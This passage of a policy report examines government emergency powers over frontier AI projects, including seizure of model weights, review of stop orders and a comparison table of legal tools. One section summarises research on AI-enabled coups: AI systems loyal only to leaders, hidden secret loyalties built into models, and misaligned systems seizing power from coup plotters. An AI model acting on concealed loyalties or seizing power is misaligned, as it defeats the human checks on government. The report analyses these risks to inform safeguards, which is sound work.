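In September Trump renewed the emergency that President Bush declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 25th yearly renewal in a row, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, said a companion order on terrorist financing kept being renewed "because letting the authority lapse was unthinkable". Another emergency, declared in August 2001, kept export controls in force after the export law lapsed. Congress passed a permanent replacement for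 that law in 2018, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency.

Most of these emergencies support sanctions that Congress has largely accepted, so their age alone does not prove abuse. But presidents can put an old emergency to new uses. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, amended the 2015 emergency over foreign hacking so that American cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models. An emergency declared to pause one dangerous training run could similarly become a permanent system for approving every training run.

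### Keeping what the state took

In 1942 the US government seized General Aniline & Film, an American maker of dyes and film, because it believed that the German chemical group I.G. Farben controlled the company through a Swiss firm. Germany surrendered in 1945, but the government held on to the company until 1965 while the Swiss firm sued for its return. The government then sold it and kept most of the proceeds.

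More recently, the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs after the government had collected about $175 billion, which it then owed back to importers, according to Fair Observer's *US Supreme Court Curtails Presidential Emergency Powers*.

The government could refund the tariffs and sell the company, but giving back a model is much harder because officials could return the weights to the developer and keep a copy. They would also have learned how the model works, and the developer might never find out what they had used it for.

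### How a seized model could weaken checks on government

Courts and legislatures can restrain a government partly because its own staff may refuse to help it break the law. Soldiers can disobey, civil servants can leak documents, and prosecutors can resign. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint in three ways:

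- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Developers could build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, planning and hacking.

A state takeover would make all three easier. A single chain of command would decide whom the model obeys, secrecy would keep outside auditors away, and the government could deny the model to everyone else. The developer could also no longer refuse the government, as Anthropic did in February, because the government would hold the weights and not need the developer's consent.

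Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the most likely people to stage such a coup, which could happen without military force. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) includes a scenario in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. This scenario is the most relevant to emergency powers because the leaders would begin with lawful authority.

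The argument assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, and that governments will be willing to let it replace their staff. No government has yet replaced its soldiers or civil servants in this way. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests that exclusive access would not last, because rivals and eventually open models tend to catch up. That would weaken a government's monopoly, but the essay warns that it would let smaller groups attempt a coup. A lead of a few months might be enough for a government that already controls the police and the army to seize power.

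Critics also disagree about how a human coup would affect the risk of AI taking power. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that people attempting a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power instead, because they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. If so, a government that seized a runaway project and used it would increase the danger that justified the seizure.

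Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments set rules for their own use of advanced AI, increase oversight of frontier projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The last recommendation counts against merging the leading companies into one national project. Keeping projects private doesn't remove the risk, since a company's leader could also try to use AI to seize power.

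### What happens when there is no lawful tool

If these dangers lead lawmakers to refuse the government any new power to stop AI projects, a frightened government will probably act anyway, using whatever existing law it can find. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, explains that emergency powers exist because a crisis may need a response that ordinary law doesn't allow and Congress can't supply in time. Goitein is one of the leading critics of how presidents use these powers, but does not reject them altogether.

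The June export order shows how badly an improvised measure can fit the problem. It shut out ordinary American customers but would have let Anthropic keep training. A law written for AI could have required officials to publish their evidence and given Anthropic a quick appeal.

However, a new law only replaces improvisation if officials have to use it, and the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the export powers in place. Congress could make the new law the only lawful way to halt an AI project, just as in 1978 it limited domestic wiretapping to what two sets of statutes allowed. President Bush secretly ignored that limit after the 2001 attacks, so such a rule does not guarantee compliance. But it would put a president who bypassed the AI law in the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

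### Why fast orders need fast review

Even honest officials with good information will often stop projects by mistake if real emergencies are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials receive 10,000 alarms about AI projects and only 2% are real. If they issue a stop order in response to 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, they will issue 670 orders, 490 of them in response to false alarms.

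10,000 × 2% = 200 real alarms, leaving 9,800 false ones

200 × 90% = 180 justified orders

9,800 × 5% = 490 unjustified orders

180 ÷ (180 + 490) = about 27%

Nearly three-quarters of the orders would stop a harmless project, even though officials judged 95% of the false alarms correctly. That share depends heavily on how common real emergencies are. If 20% of alarms were real, about 82% of the orders would be justified.

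It would be better to stop projects first and review the orders quickly than to investigate each alarm for longer, which could avoid the mistakes but would leave the 180 dangerous projects running in the meantime. If an independent panel examined every order within five days, lifted 90% of the unjustified ones and mistakenly lifted 5% of the justified ones, 171 justified orders and 49 unjustified ones would remain. About 78% of the remaining orders would then be justified. A developer that had saved its checkpoints would lose five days, compared with the 55 days that the steel companies waited for the Supreme Court.

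### Which safeguards have held

Courts have the best record of checking misuse, mainly when a statute sets clear limits for them to enforce. The tariff ruling is one example. Diamond reports another, in which a judge appointed by Trump blocked him from taking control of Oregon's National Guard and called his reasons "simply untethered to facts". But courts often refuse to decide whether an emergency exists at all, and nearly 100 statutory powers require only a declared emergency. Diamond wants judges to look harder at such cases, for instance by holding evidentiary hearings and allowing broad access to government documents.

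Narrow triggers therefore give judges something to check. They also leave gaps, since a project that was merely improving too fast might not meet any of them. Congress could write a trigger based on the pace of research, but with uncertainty ranges as wide as METR's, officials could often argue either that the trigger had been met or that it had not.

Independent technical findings could narrow that uncertainty, but few emergency laws require them, so there is little evidence of how well this works. In the dispute over Fable, the Commerce Department and Anthropic both claimed support from the same government testing centre. Requiring the centre to publish its findings would have helped outsiders judge who was right. The testers would also need protection from dismissal. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures.

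Expiry dates work when only the legislature can extend them and no other law offers a substitute. In August 2025 Trump took control of Washington's police under a law with a 30-day limit. He threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control, but Goitein points out that none of the 137 powers it would unlock covers the police. Congress did not extend the limit, and his control ended. Expiry did much less to limit his tariffs. After the Supreme Court's ruling he used a trade law with a 150-day limit, and when that ran out in July 2026, he announced tariffs under another law with no such limit, according to *July 26, 2026* (Richardson, 2026). An annual deadline that the president can extend by publishing a notice is weaker still. In 2018 Trump renewed an emergency concerning Iran two months late, and it stayed in force.

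Reports to the legislature have achieved little on their own. Truman reported the steel seizure to Congress twice and got no response. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution, and Congress fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. The Brennan Center lists only one emergency that Congress ended, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023.

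Many reformers want emergencies to end by default rather than continue. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a government watchdog, proposes that an emergency end after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend it. According to Connecticut Public (2025), a bill with this rule passed one committee by 13 votes to 1 and another unanimously, but it did not become law. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress in November to begin enacting limits, but a president could veto those too. Congress may find it easier to put a 30-day limit in a new AI law, since a president who wants the power has to accept the limit with it.

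Nobody has tested a rule on who holds a model's weights. The safest arrangement is probably to leave the encrypted weights with the developer and divide the key among the developer, a court and a technical inspector, so that none of them can run the model without the other two. The law could then let the government test the model but not use it for anything else.

### The powers compared

The table applies the seven questions from the start of this report to the main powers. The two American bills are not law, and several entries rest on legal arguments that no court has ruled on.

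| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Reaches training and internal use? | Review | When it ends | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export letter | Risk of use by certain foreign military intelligence services | Commerce Department | Same day | Only through foreign staff | Courts, very narrowly | When Commerce relents | Developer |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Defence need, and sometimes scarcity | President | Days | Possibly, by diverting chips | Courts, usually deferential | When withdrawn, or if the Act lapses | Developer |
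| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | President | Same day | Only with a foreign interest in the property | Courts, usually within weeks or months | After a year, unless renewed | Developer |
| Inherent presidential power | President's own judgment | President | Same day | Yes, while the company obeys | Courts, within weeks | When a court or the president ends it | Possibly the state |
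| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Listed incident that has occurred | Homeland Security secretary | Same day | Use of a covered model; training unclear | Secretary, then an appeals court | No expiry date | Developer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Unapproved training above the threshold, or a banned system | New department | Before a run starts | Training, yes; internal use unclear | Probably courts | Ban is permanent; pause ends once rules exist | State may seize or destroy them |
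| EU AI Act | Breach of the Act or systemic risk | European Commission | Same day for interim measures, months for fines | Mostly no | EU courts | No fixed date | Developer |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Serious damage that is happening or about to happen | Ministers | Hours to a day | Yes, within Britain | Parliament within seven days, and courts | After 30 days, unless remade | Whoever the regulations name |
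| China's Emergency Response Law | Usually an emergency that has happened | Local government or State Council | Probably a day or two | Yes | Local legislature; courts unlikely to intervene | When the government says the danger is under control | Possibly the state |
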